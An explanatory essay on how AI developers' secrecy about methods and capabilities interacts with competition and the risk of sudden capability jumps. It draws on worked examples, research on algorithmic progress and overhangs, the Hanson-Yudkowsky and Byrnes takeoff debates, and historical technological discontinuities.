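# Secrecy about AI breakthroughs, competition between developers and the risk of sudden capability jumps

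## What AI developers keep secret, and what counts as a sudden jump

AI developers such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek compete to build the most capable general-purpose AI models. A developer can get ahead by spending more on chips, electricity and data, or by finding a better method, such as a new model design or a better training procedure. For most of the 2010s, the leading laboratories published their methods in enough detail for outsiders to copy them. Most no longer do, and some run models in-house that outsiders have never seen.

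This secrecy bears on an old worry in AI safety, that AI capability could rise suddenly rather than gradually. A sudden rise may not leave enough time to test a model for dangerous abilities, pass a law, or repair software that the model can attack. Secrecy could make sudden jumps more likely, because secrets tend to surprise people when they come out. It could also make them less likely, because an unshared method reaches fewer people with the computing power to exploit it. Both arguments are partly right, because "secrecy" covers two different practices and "sudden jump" covers at least three different events.

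### What an algorithmic breakthrough is

The usual example is the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's large language models. Before researchers at Google introduced it in 2017, many language models used the LSTM (long short-term memory), which processes a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. A transformer compares the words of a passage directly with one another. It can also process a whole passage in parallel during training, which suits modern chips.

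In 2017, a developer using an LSTM could get a better model by buying more computing power or by switching to a newer design, the transformer. Researchers compare the two options by estimating how many times as much computing power the old design would need to match the new one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments that trained both designs at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a fairly undemanding level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. At the amounts of computing power typical of 2017, the estimated gap was about 77 times. A laboratory that switched therefore gained, by rewriting some code, roughly what a cluster dozens of times larger would have given it.

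An algorithmic breakthrough is a new method that either yields much more capability from the same computing power and data or provides a capability that no amount of them gave before. The transformer is an example of the first kind. An example of the second would be a training method that let a model keep learning reliably from its own work, if models without the method could not do this at any size. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda on preventing AI catastrophes, covers both kinds when it describes "algorithmic secrets" as insights that could let developers train powerful models with fewer resources or unlock new capabilities.

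*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) compares the gain from the transformer with the total gain from better algorithms over nine years. It uses a sevenfold gain for the transformer, lower than the 77-fold figure, and a factor of about 20,000 for the total. Because improvements multiply, the transformer's share is calculated with logarithms: log 7 divided by log 20,000 is about 0.2. The transformer therefore accounts for about a fifth of the total, or nearly two years of the field's progress. Part of the gap between sevenfold and 77-fold is presumably real, because the transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computing power used, and no single number is right for all amounts.

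Other improvements help by about the same proportion at every scale. In the 2025 experiments, this was true of the choice between two common optimisers (the rules that adjust a model's internal numbers during training). The difference matters for secrecy because an improvement like a better optimiser gives every developer about the same proportional gain, whereas one like the transformer gives the most to whoever has the biggest computing cluster.

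Methods are also easier to hide than computing power. A data centre needs land, a power supply and a great many chips, and outsiders can often estimate its size. A method may fit in a few pages, and rivals have little to observe while it stays secret. Once they know it, copying it costs very little compared with building a data centre.

### Technique secrecy and capability secrecy

*Technique secrecy* means withholding how a developer built or trained a system: its architecture (the internal design), size, data, computing power and training procedure. *Capability secrecy* means withholding what a system can do, or that it exists.

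Developers of commercial chatbots usually practise strict technique secrecy but very little capability secrecy. They say almost nothing about why a chatbot works, but anybody with a subscription can find out what it does. When a company runs a model only for its own staff, outsiders may not know what it does or why it works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identifies these internally deployed systems, which include any models that a laboratory uses to speed up its own research, as an area where the public and policymakers know particularly little.

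The distinction also applies to "open" AI. When a developer releases a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the finished model, anyone can download, run and test it. That ends capability secrecy about the model but may not end technique secrecy, because the weights don't come with the training data or an account of the training, and it is hard to work out from the finished model how it was made.

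### Frontier jumps, lead jumps and disclosure jumps

A *frontier jump* is a sudden rise in the best capability that any developer has, whether or not anyone else knows about it. A *lead jump* is a sudden widening of one developer's advantage over the others. A *disclosure jump* is a sudden rise in what the public knows to be possible, when a developer reveals progress it made earlier. "Sudden" means fast relative to the recent trend, for example two years' worth of ordinary progress within a month.

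One secret can push these in opposite directions. In an invented example, a laboratory called Alder owns 100 units of computing power and its only serious rival, Birch, owns 400. Each laboratory's score is its computing power times the efficiency of its methods. Today's methods have an efficiency of 1, so Birch leads by 400 to 100. Alder's researchers then find a method that makes each unit ten times as useful.

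If Alder publishes, Birch applies the method to its larger cluster and its score rises from 400 to 4,000, so the frontier rises tenfold. If Alder keeps the method secret, its own score rises from 100 to 1,000 while Birch stays at 400, so the frontier rises only by a factor of 2.5. Secrecy makes the frontier jump smaller but creates a lead jump, because Alder goes from a quarter of Birch's score to two and a half times that score almost overnight. Publication would have prevented the lead jump.

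It matters a good deal that Alder was the smaller of the two. If Birch makes the discovery, silence does nothing to restrain the frontier and multiplies Birch's lead by ten:

| Who finds the method | What the finder does | Best score (400 before) | Gap afterwards (Birch 4× ahead before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Publishes | 4,000 | Birch 4× ahead |
| Alder | Keeps it secret | 1,000 | Alder 2.5× ahead |
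| Birch | Publishes | 4,000 | Birch 4× ahead |
| Birch | Keeps it secret | 4,000 | Birch 40× ahead |

The example so far covers only technique secrecy. Suppose that Alder also hides the new model itself, and that over the following year its staff improve it in small steps from 1,000 to 2,000 while Birch makes no progress. On release day, the best publicly known score rises from 400 to 2,000. This is a fivefold disclosure jump, but the frontier itself rose by a factor of 2.5 when Alder found the method and then doubled gradually over the year. If Alder had announced the model's abilities from the start and kept only the method secret, the public would have seen the smaller jump and the gradual rise as they happened.

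The example leaves out a lot, including the time Birch would need to retrain its models and the chance that its researchers might find the method on their own. The tenfold rise after publication also assumes that Birch already has 400 units ready to use the method, which later sections call an overhang. If the method's advantage grew with scale, as the transformer's does, Birch would gain more than tenfold from Alder's paper, and publication would raise the frontier further.

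Forecasters often avoid these complications by assuming that methods spread among developers. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which argues that small developers' models will catch up with the frontier, assumes that every developer benefits from each gain in algorithmic efficiency. The paper acknowledges that this is a simplification, since a leading company may keep its innovations from the rest of the industry, which could substantially slow smaller developers' progress. In the paper's model, smaller developers still catch up in the long run, provided that shared progress never stops altogether. How realistic the assumption is depends on what developers publish, which has changed a great deal in ten years.

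### How the leading laboratories stopped publishing their methods

Google published the transformer in 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*, and its rivals built on it. OpenAI was then publicly committed to openness. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) recounts that OpenAI's founders said at its launch in 2015 that they would encourage researchers to publish code and would share any patents with the world.

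In private, OpenAI's leaders expected the openness to end. On 2 January 2016 Elon Musk, one of the founders, forwarded to colleagues a message from a correspondent who thought open-sourcing AI might increase the danger to the world and linked to a blog essay arguing this. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied that the essay was concerned with a *hard takeoff*, a very rapid rise in an AI system's abilities. He summarised its argument that if a hard takeoff happens, and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, sharing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with overwhelming amounts of hardware to build the unsafe one. Sutskever wrote that it would "make sense to start being less open" as the field came nearer to building AI. He thought everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". The full reply is in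 a transcript of the emails that sdan (2024) posted on GitHub.

So a fear of sudden jumps was part of the case for secrecy from very early on. In the same reply, Sutskever also called sharing everything the right strategy "in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". OpenAI (2024) made the exchange public eight years later, during a lawsuit by Musk, to show that he had accepted the plan (he answered "Yup"). Its blog post left out the hard-takeoff passage and ended the quotation before the remark about recruitment, though UPI (2024), a news agency, printed that remark the next day. The emails are good evidence of what the founders thought in 2016, but weaker evidence of why OpenAI later withheld any particular thing.

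Another email in the same release gives a purely competitive reason, which is almost exactly Alder's problem. In January 2018 a correspondent whose name OpenAI blacked out told Musk that any published advance could be re-implemented almost at once, and that advances in algorithms do little without scale. The correspondent argued that OpenAI could not match Google's resources, so its open research might be making things worse and helping Google "for free", since Google could copy each advance and apply it at scale.

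In the first well-known case of withholding, in 2019, OpenAI held back a finished model rather than a method. It released GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its day, in stages, starting with a smaller, less capable version and releasing the full version later. OpenAI said at the time that people might use the model maliciously, for example to mass-produce misleading news stories. It delayed access to the full model but described the work in a paper and showed samples of the model's writing, so this was neither strict technique secrecy nor strict capability secrecy.

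OpenAI also withheld technical details of its later GPT models. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) compares the documents that came with each generation. GPT-3 came with a large research paper in 2020. GPT-4 came with a long technical report in March 2023, but the report left out the architecture, number of parameters, hardware, computing power used in training, dataset construction and training method. In the report, OpenAI cited the competitive landscape and the safety implications of models on that scale as its reasons. For later models, the available information is scattered across system cards (documents on a model's tests and risks), launch posts and web pages.

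Secrecy about techniques makes breakthroughs harder to recognise. When a new model is much better than the last, outsiders can see the improvement but often can't tell whether the developer found a better method, spent more on training, selected better data or improved the software around the model. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* lists all of these as explanations that can't be ruled out without the undisclosed details.

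Google, which had published the transformer openly, also became more secretive. On 1 April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had tightened its publication rules. According to Investing.com's summary, *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), the rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and required researchers to get several approvals before publishing. Three former DeepMind scientists described a reluctance to release studies that could help competitors or make Google's Gemini model compare badly with its rivals. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the story drew on seven current and former staff. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to advancing research while balancing strategic and competitive interests, which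 reads more like a defence of the policy than a denial.

Some of the work that DeepMind held back showed Google's own models performing worse, and some exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Withholding a poor result is also capability secrecy, but unlike hiding a model's strengths, it can lead the public to overestimate what exists. A later disclosure would then be a disappointment rather than a sudden jump.

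Some developers have been more open. In February 2023, about three weeks before GPT-4, Meta announced its language model Llama, shared the code and training details, and gave the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. The French company Mistral and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek later released weights of their own.

### How much developers disclose now

Releasing models' weights for download has not made developers' methods public again. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) scored the documentation of 41 releases with downloadable weights on 24 yes-or-no questions about pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a mass of text. For 14 of them, the developers had also released much of the code and data, or enough information for others to reproduce the work, and those releases scored between 14 and 18. The other 27 averaged 5.2, and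 none scored above 10.

Scores within model families have tended to fall, though not steeply. Across 24 comparisons between one release and the next, the score fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. DeepSeek's releases scored 6 three times in a row, then 5, 4 and 3. Llama went from 10 to 6 and back up to 8. The marking was strict, and several reports got no credit for partial figures on computing power, so a low score doesn't always mean that the developer disclosed nothing. Still, only two of the 41 releases met the standard for reporting the computing power used in the final training run, which is one of the numbers an outsider would need to tell whether an improvement came from a better method or from more computing power.

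Users have also shifted toward models whose training data is undisclosed. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models with disclosed training data made up over 79% of downloads in 2022 but only 39% in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) graded 13 developers on how much they reveal about their models. The five that release the weights of their main models scored higher on average than the eight that don't, mostly because of IBM and AI21 Labs. Those two averaged 82.5, more than three times the average of the other three, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta.

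Another way to measure openness is to count the scientific papers companies publish. In July 2026 John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who studies how science works, and his colleagues posted a study on the preprint server bioRxiv. It covered all 317 AI "unicorns" (private companies valued above $1 billion) that existed at some point between 1998 and 2025. 许 (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper"), described the method and results for *China Science Daily*. The team searched for journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints, and counted a paper only if a company researcher was its first or corresponding author, which they took as a sign that the company had contributed substantially. This left 2,077 publications, 1,389 of them peer-reviewed and 688 preprints.

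More than half of the companies had no qualifying paper. The top 5% of companies collected over 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone had nearly 40%. Only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more qualifying papers. Together, the unicorns produced about 0.1% of all AI papers published in 2025.

These figures are a rough guide to how much companies keep their techniques secret. The team did not count blog posts or company technical reports. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, told 许 that many AI companies now publish in those forms, sometimes with code or datasets, because peer review can take months or years. Ghosh would rather ask whether a company has released enough for others to check the work and build on it. The team also included only private companies, which leaves out Google and Meta, two of the largest publishers in the field. Many of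 the 317 presumably build products on other companies' models, so they may have few methods worth hiding.

OpenAI is the most-cited company in the sample, yet it withheld the architecture of GPT-4. A developer can publish many papers and still keep back the few methods that would most help a rival, and counting its papers would not reveal this.

### Why developers withhold

Profit is the most commonly cited reason for secrecy. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* attributes the growing number of unpublished algorithmic insights to commercial interests. 许 interviewed two researchers who explained why the incentive is so strong in AI. Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas said AI companies often gain little by disclosing a technical advance, whereas in pharmaceuticals a patent can protect a published discovery. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta called the transformer paper the standard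 cautionary tale, because Google patented some aspects of the technology and nobody paid Google for it.

The law also encourages secrecy. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a legal study, explains that trade secrecy became the default protection for algorithms partly because copyright and patents protect them poorly. Information qualifies as a trade secret if it is not generally known, it has economic value for that reason, and its holder takes reasonable precautions to keep it secret. A company therefore gives up this protection if it publishes a method, and may lose it through carelessness. The study adds that outsiders cannot judge whether an algorithm meets these conditions without seeing it, and showing it to them could destroy the secret, so most companies simply assert that they have one.

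Developers withhold some information more to avoid lawsuits or protect their reputations than to keep it from rivals. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), a study of what different groups need to know about generative AI, mentions copyright infringement among the risks that lead companies to withhold details of their models. A plaintiff could use a full list of training data as evidence. DeepMind's reported reluctance to publish unflattering comparisons is an example of secrecy that protects a developer's reputation.

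A company with a strong model usually wants customers and investors to know what it can do, but has commercial reasons to keep its techniques secret. Worries about misuse, safety and foreign rivals can justify hiding either the capabilities or the techniques.

Misuse means using a model or a method to do deliberate harm. OpenAI gave the risk of misuse as its reason for releasing GPT-2 in stages, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that governments and developers may have to restrict publication of the most dangerous algorithmic secrets for the same reason. In 2026, after its Claude Mythos model had found thousands of vulnerabilities in widely used software, Anthropic publicised this ability but limited the full version to a small group of trusted partners, Sherwood News reports.

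The safety motive concerns a model that its own makers fail to control, whatever their intentions. Sutskever's 2016 email combines this with misuse, describing a scenario in which an unscrupulous person is involved but the harm comes from an unsafe AI in a hard takeoff. OpenAI cited safety again in the GPT-4 report, in the same sentence as competition. When a decision serves both ends, outsiders can't tell from it which one motivated the company, and the people inside may not be entirely sure either.

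Secrecy aimed at rival states comes mostly from governments. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists legal precedents for protecting algorithmic secrets, drawn largely from national security: rules on classified information, the US Invention Secrecy Act, and export controls on weapons technology. In mid-2026 the US government acted on this kind of concern, but it restricted access to models rather than publication of methods. Days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and the restricted Mythos 5 to its partners, the Trump administration cited national security and ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including some of its own employees. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone.

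## How one missing idea can produce a sudden jump

In the Alder and Birch example, each laboratory's score was its computing power times the efficiency of its methods. Forecasters call that product *effective compute*. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, defines it as the computation behind a model, adjusted for algorithmic efficiency. In symbols,

E = A × T,

where T is the computing power a developer uses for training and A is how much its algorithms get out of each unit. Doubling A is worth as much as doubling the number of chips.

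Many improvements in AI fit this formula reasonably well. It doesn't work when a capability can't exist without a particular idea, because then there is nothing for the idea to multiply. The likelihood of a sudden jump depends heavily on how many such ideas, if any, are still missing.

### When a delay makes the jump bigger

Suppose researchers find an idea that triples efficiency. A developer that adopts it triples its effective compute, whether the idea is found now or two years later. The delay would cause the field to lose two years of benefit, but it wouldn't make the eventual jump any larger.

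Now suppose the missing idea is the method that lets a model keep learning reliably from its own work, and that the ability is absent without it. When someone finds the method, the first model to use it can draw on all the computing power then in place. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the training budgets of notable models have grown 4.1-fold a year. At a round fourfold, a delay of two years means that 4 × 4 = 16 times as much computing power is waiting for the idea:

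| | Idea arrives now | Idea arrives in two years |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power in place | 1 | 16 |
| Effective compute, if the idea triples efficiency | 1 → 3 | 16 → 48 |
| Computing power behind the new capability, if the idea makes it possible | 0 → 1 | 0 → 16 |

Writers on AI call this already available computing power an *overhang*. Sixteen times as much computing power doesn't mean sixteen times the ability, and chips built for today's models may suit the new method badly. Still, the first system to use the method would start out much more capable than it would have been two years earlier.

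An overhang only builds up if somebody keeps buying chips while the idea is missing. Few companies would spend billions on hardware for a method that nobody has, but companies are spending billions on hardware for today's language models, and a new method could use the same data centres. If one laboratory finds the idea and keeps it secret, its rivals still lack the idea but go on accumulating the computing power needed to use it.

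The transformer falls between the two rows of the table. It improved on a capability that LSTMs already had, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that its gain over them grew from 77-fold in 2017 to 352-fold at 2023 levels of computing power. The second figure is for an early transformer without later refinements, so it probably understates the growth. If nobody had thought of the transformer until 2023, and laboratories had somehow kept scaling up LSTMs, the gain that actually arrived over six years would have come all at once.

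*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers a formula for an extreme version of this case:

capability = min(A, T) × T.

Better algorithms raise capability only until A equals T. Beyond that, they have no further effect until computing power grows. Suppose A and T both start at 10, giving a capability of 100. If T grows to 160 while A stays at 10, capability reaches 1,600. An idea that then raises A to 160 lifts capability to 25,600, a sixteenfold jump. If the same idea had come at the start, it would have had no immediate effect, and capability would have climbed smoothly to 25,600 as the chips arrived. But the same paper adds that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were scaling up. In that case, ideas and computing power tend to arrive together, and large overhangs should be rare.

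### How many ideas are missing

A new capability may need several ideas, which different people may find. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, gives a small model of this in an endnote. Suppose that building an advanced AI takes k key ideas, and that each researcher hits on any particular one of them at a rate of r per year. After y years, a researcher working alone has a given idea with probability

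p = 1 − e^(−ry).

A group of n researchers who tell one another everything finds ideas n times as fast, so its probability of having a given idea is

q = 1 − e^(−rny).

Each needs all k ideas, so their chances of success are p^k and q^k, and the group is (q/p)^k times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. Take ry = 0.1, which would describe someone who finds a given idea about once a century and works for ten years, and a group of ten:

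| Ideas needed | Lone researcher succeeds | Group of ten succeeds | Group's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 63% | about 6.6 times |
| 5 | about 1 in 128,000 | 10% | about 12,900 times |

Ten people are less than ten times as likely as one person to find a single missing idea, because some of them repeat a colleague's discovery. The group's advantage over one person compounds when there are five ideas to find.

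These figures assume that no researcher learns anything from outside their own group. If everybody publishes and four of the five ideas are already common knowledge, only one idea is left to find, and the lone researcher's chance rises from 1 in 128,000 to nearly 1 in 10. The chance that at least one of ten people working separately finds it is 63%, the same as for the group of ten. Under complete secrecy, the chance that any of those ten would find all five ideas is about 1 in 12,800.

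Bostrom concludes that if there is a hardware overhang and one last algorithmic invention sets off a rapid rise in AI capability, openness makes it more likely that a small group will trigger the rise and control what follows. This depends on the overhang, because without it the group might not have enough computing power to use the invention. If computing power is scarce, Bostrom expects openness to have the opposite effect, because everyone has the same algorithms and influence goes to whoever owns the most hardware, which is more often a government or a large company.

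Bostrom calls the model too simple to be realistic. One important simplification is that secrecy is symmetrical, whereas in practice a large laboratory can read everything that academics and small companies publish while keeping its own results back. This gives the laboratory a bigger advantage than if everyone published, though the small groups are better off than under complete secrecy. The model also covers only who makes the jump. It doesn't cover the size of the jump, which depends on the overhang, or whether openness brings the last idea sooner.

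### Many small ideas or a few large ones

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, have argued since 2008 about what the missing ideas are like. The argument began on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for.

Hanson argued from economic history that growth comes mostly from many small innovations, each useful in a limited range of tasks, and that these spread as firms copy, trade and hire from one another. He expected AI to develop in much the same way. He thought one team could race ahead of the rest of the world only if it found an innovation far larger than almost any in the past and kept others from using it.

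Yudkowsky took the evolution of the brain as evidence that a few changes to the design of a mind can make an enormous difference. Human brains resemble chimpanzee brains and diverged from them only a few million years ago, yet humans have built cities and gone to the Moon. He concluded that a small team with the right insights could overtake everyone else, particularly if its AI could then improve itself. In 2017 he cited AlphaGo Zero, a fairly simple DeepMind program that taught itself Go from scratch and surpassed the best earlier programs within days. Hanson replied that success at one board game was weak evidence about how many ideas general intelligence needs.

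Hanson makes two independent claims, that innovations are small and that they are shared. Secrecy undermines only the second, and the frontier can't jump unless at least one idea is large. A laboratory that keeps hundreds of small improvements secret can build a long lead, but it does so gradually because the improvements come one at a time. Rivals might be shocked when the laboratory finally released a model, even though its progress had been steady.

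### Byrnes's case for a jump from a new paradigm

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, defends something close to Yudkowsky's view. ("Foom" is slang for an AI's very rapid rise to superhuman ability.) Byrnes believes that large language models will never reach artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in practically every field. He doesn't argue for that belief in the essay, but he does argue that another kind of learning algorithm could reach superintelligence, and that the change would be abrupt.

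Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He regards it as more or less one learning algorithm, repeated across about 100 million similar units. The instructions for building a brain have to fit into a rather small genome. The same basic design has worked, without modification, for farming, computers and rockets, none of which had any obvious counterpart on the African savannah. He infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", which nobody has yet discovered.

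Byrnes derives several estimates from this, all of them guesses. One gaming-grade graphics card might be enough to train a human-level system from scratch. Once the new approach does something impressive enough to look relevant to general AI, reaching superintelligence might take another 0 to 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast built around language models, puts the same gap at millions of person-years. Byrnes expects the step to take at most two calendar years, and possibly no time at all if a single training run crosses both thresholds.

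He compares this to AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a system to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but getting it from there to far beyond human level takes little more. Language models, in his account, gained most of their power by imitating human text, which gave them impressive abilities early but limited them to what people already know. A system that doesn't learn by imitation would look useless for longer and then improve much faster.

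This scenario doesn't require AI to improve AI, although Byrnes thinks that could shorten the period further. If one graphics card can train a human-level system, the world already has far more computing power than the idea needs, a surplus called an overhang. Byrnes expects the world to have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of such systems.

Byrnes's scenario is close to Bostrom's special case, with plentiful hardware, a missing idea and a research literature open to anyone. Byrnes worries about researchers who experiment with small models and post their papers and code online. He thinks tens of thousands of actors around the world could train a superintelligence once they knew how. He sees no way to slow the last step deliberately unless one group is far ahead, keeps its algorithms extremely secret, and spends its lead on testing. He expects even that to delay the step by months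 rather than years. If the method became known, the rise in capabilities would be sharper still, which is one of his objections to banning closed-source AI.

One objection is that if such a powerful method existed, someone would already have found it, given how much money is at stake. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly when they could have appeared years earlier, but he lists exceptions such as wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that was still open when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. A proof found with AI settled it in November 2026. The example still supports his narrower point that a problem can stay unsolved for a very long time despite strong incentives. But Byrnes also argued that language models would play only a supporting role in finding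 the new paradigm, much as code libraries and search engines do. That is harder to believe now. His fallback is that who finds it makes little difference to his argument.

In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, a reader on the forum LessWrong objected that several designs unlike the transformer, including Mamba and xLSTM, match its performance without substantially exceeding it. This suggests that the designs share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. Another reader answered that the bottleneck might lie in their shared approach, which is roughly what Byrnes believes. The evidence therefore counts against a large gain from a somewhat different neural network, but less so against a large gain from a very different approach.

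Others asked why anyone should expect the discovery soon, since neuroscientists have been looking for the brain's algorithm for decades. One commenter pointed to the falling price of computing. A training run that uses about as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime cost roughly $200,000 at the time and might cost $30,000 five years later, so experimenting is now affordable for many more people. The commenter thought that cheaper computing and growing investment alone should not raise anyone's estimate of the chance of a discovery within ten years above about 25%.

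A more damaging reply, posted on the Alignment Forum copy of *Foom & Doom 1*, accepts that there is a simple core but denies that this would make the last stage of research quick. A short algorithm can still take years of trial and error to get right. Byrnes answers a similar point by asking what would delay researchers at that stage, and says he can't think of anything. That is a fair challenge, but people often can't name a project's obstacles before they start it, and the estimate of 0 to 30 person-years depends largely on there being no obstacles.

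### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for sudden jumps in 38 historical technology trends, from the height of buildings to the temperature at which materials superconduct (Grace, 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). The researchers extrapolated each trend and measured how many years early each advance arrived. Ten events clearly brought at least a century's worth of progress at once.

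At least one such event occurred in 32% of the trends. That is too high an estimate for technology in general, because the group went looking for jumps. It started from around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have changed discontinuously, many of them from answers to questions on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019). *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate check of 50 technologies, found "big" discontinuities in 12. Its rough guess is that a closer look would confirm a third of these as large and clear, or 8% of the 50.

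Large jumps were rare, at about one per trend per thousand years, but they accounted for about 14% of all the progress in the trends. The 14% figure is probably the better guide for AI, because AI has made a great deal of progress in a few years.

Some of the ten events show how an overhang works outside computing. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane flew at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the speed of the record ocean liner a few years later. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have beaten the trend in crossing times by only about six years. But a non-stop crossing needed a range of about 1,600 miles, which aeroplanes did not reach until 1919. By then they were much faster, and the first non-stop crossing averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. The crossing record improved suddenly, although aeroplanes had been getting faster for years.

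Ballistic missiles also produced a sudden jump in 1957, when they cut the minimum delivery time between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. A missile that coasts for most of its flight has to go extremely fast to reach another continent, so the first one to do so was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. Grace notes that someone watching rocket speeds could have predicted this jump. A jump in AI could also be predictable, but only if outsiders can see the trend leading up to it.

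Nuclear weapons are the closest example of a missing idea producing a sudden jump. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. They used a newly discovered physical process, needed a critical mass of material to work at all, and came out of the Manhattan Project, which cost about $23 billion in 2018 money. The project was secret, so the public learned of the bomb only after it was used. Secrecy made the disclosure abrupt, but the jump was large because of the physics and the investment.

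The lack of a substantial discontinuity in Grace's two AI-related trends, chess programs and image recognition, is weaker evidence against a jump in AI than it looks, though it is probably the best-known argument against one from the study. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* counts a discontinuity as substantial only if it brings at least ten years of progress at once. In image recognition, AlexNet, the neural network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, was a few years ahead of a short trend. A jump of that size is small by the study's standard, but in present-day AI it would be enough to catch regulators and safety researchers unprepared.

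Grace also found far fewer jumps in broad measures of performance than in particular features of products, such as the size of a ship. A jump in general AI ability should therefore be less likely than a jump in a single skill, such as finding software vulnerabilities, though one skill may be enough to do serious harm.

### Where the gains in AI have come from

Older measurements give Hanson's view some support. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) quotes a 2013 survey by Grace of algorithms for chess, Go, physics simulation and other problems. Improvements were mostly incremental and formed a fairly smooth curve. Grace warned that researchers tend to measure fields that are doing well, but this bias is more likely to exaggerate the speed of progress than its smoothness.

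*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that progress in language models has been more uneven. Hans Gundlach and colleagues took a small transformer and undid its improvements one at a time, measuring how much more computing power it then needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two, and together they reduced it by less than a factor of ten. Multiplying the separate gains overstates what the improvements achieve in combination.

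The team then extrapolated to 2023 levels of computing power and estimated a total gain of 3,360 times over an LSTM. On a logarithmic scale, two ideas account for 88% of that gain. The transformer contributes 72%, with a gain of 352 times. The rest of the 88% comes from "Chinchilla" scaling, a better rule for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more text, named after the DeepMind model that demonstrated it. It adds a gain of 3.7 times. The transformer estimate depends heavily on extrapolation, because the largest transformer in the experiments had about 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model. A small error in the estimated trend would change the 352 a lot.

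If these figures are even roughly right, Yudkowsky was right that a few ideas matter far more than the rest, and Hanson was right that ideas get shared, because Google and DeepMind published both of them. The transformer's benefits also came gradually, as developers bought the hardware to exploit it. Progress can therefore be fairly smooth even when it depends on a few large ideas, as long as they arrive before the computing power does and everybody can use them, which secrecy prevents.

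More recent work suggests that much of the progress came from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models on many combinations of representative public recipes and datasets, one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Better data raised efficiency 12-fold, and better recipes raised it 3.7-fold. Switching from the 2019 recipe and data to those of 2025 raised it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, which is well below the usual estimate of threefold a year. Data work is largely cleaning and filtering, which looks much more like Hanson's stream of small improvements than a single insight.

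Patel and Han still think ideas about models mattered, mainly because they made large amounts of computing power usable at all, by stopping training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory. That kind of gain barely shows up in experiments on small models. A laboratory that lacked one of these fixes could own a huge cluster and be unable to train a huge model on it, which is a fairly mundane kind of overhang.

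*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examines how much any one company gains from ideas it keeps to itself. It uses a regression on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to divide the differences in their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, among four causes: computing power, progress shared by the whole field, a lasting advantage of the particular developer (the "secret sauce"), and a remainder specific to each model.

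Some companies did have private technical advantages. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of each unit of computing power, and Microsoft got about 60 times as much. Shared progress made computing power 7.5 times as effective over the period. But the computing power used for the best models grew by a factor of nearly 5,000, and at the frontier it explained 80–90% of performance. Private advantages mattered mostly for making small models good. Mertens and colleagues therefore think it unlikely that any firm could stay dominant without better access to computing power.

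The variation within companies may be the more interesting result for secrecy. Among models from the ten main developers, those at the 90th percentile for efficiency made 41 times better use of computing power than those at the 10th, after allowing for who built them and when. Some of this gap comes from specialisation or fine-tuning for particular tasks. Some may also come from new private techniques, because the regression treats each company's advantage as constant and attributes any change over time to the individual model. A company's breakthrough in 2024 would therefore appear as one unusually efficient model. The computing figures are also uncertain for closed models such as GPT-4.5, whose size and training data OpenAI hasn't published.

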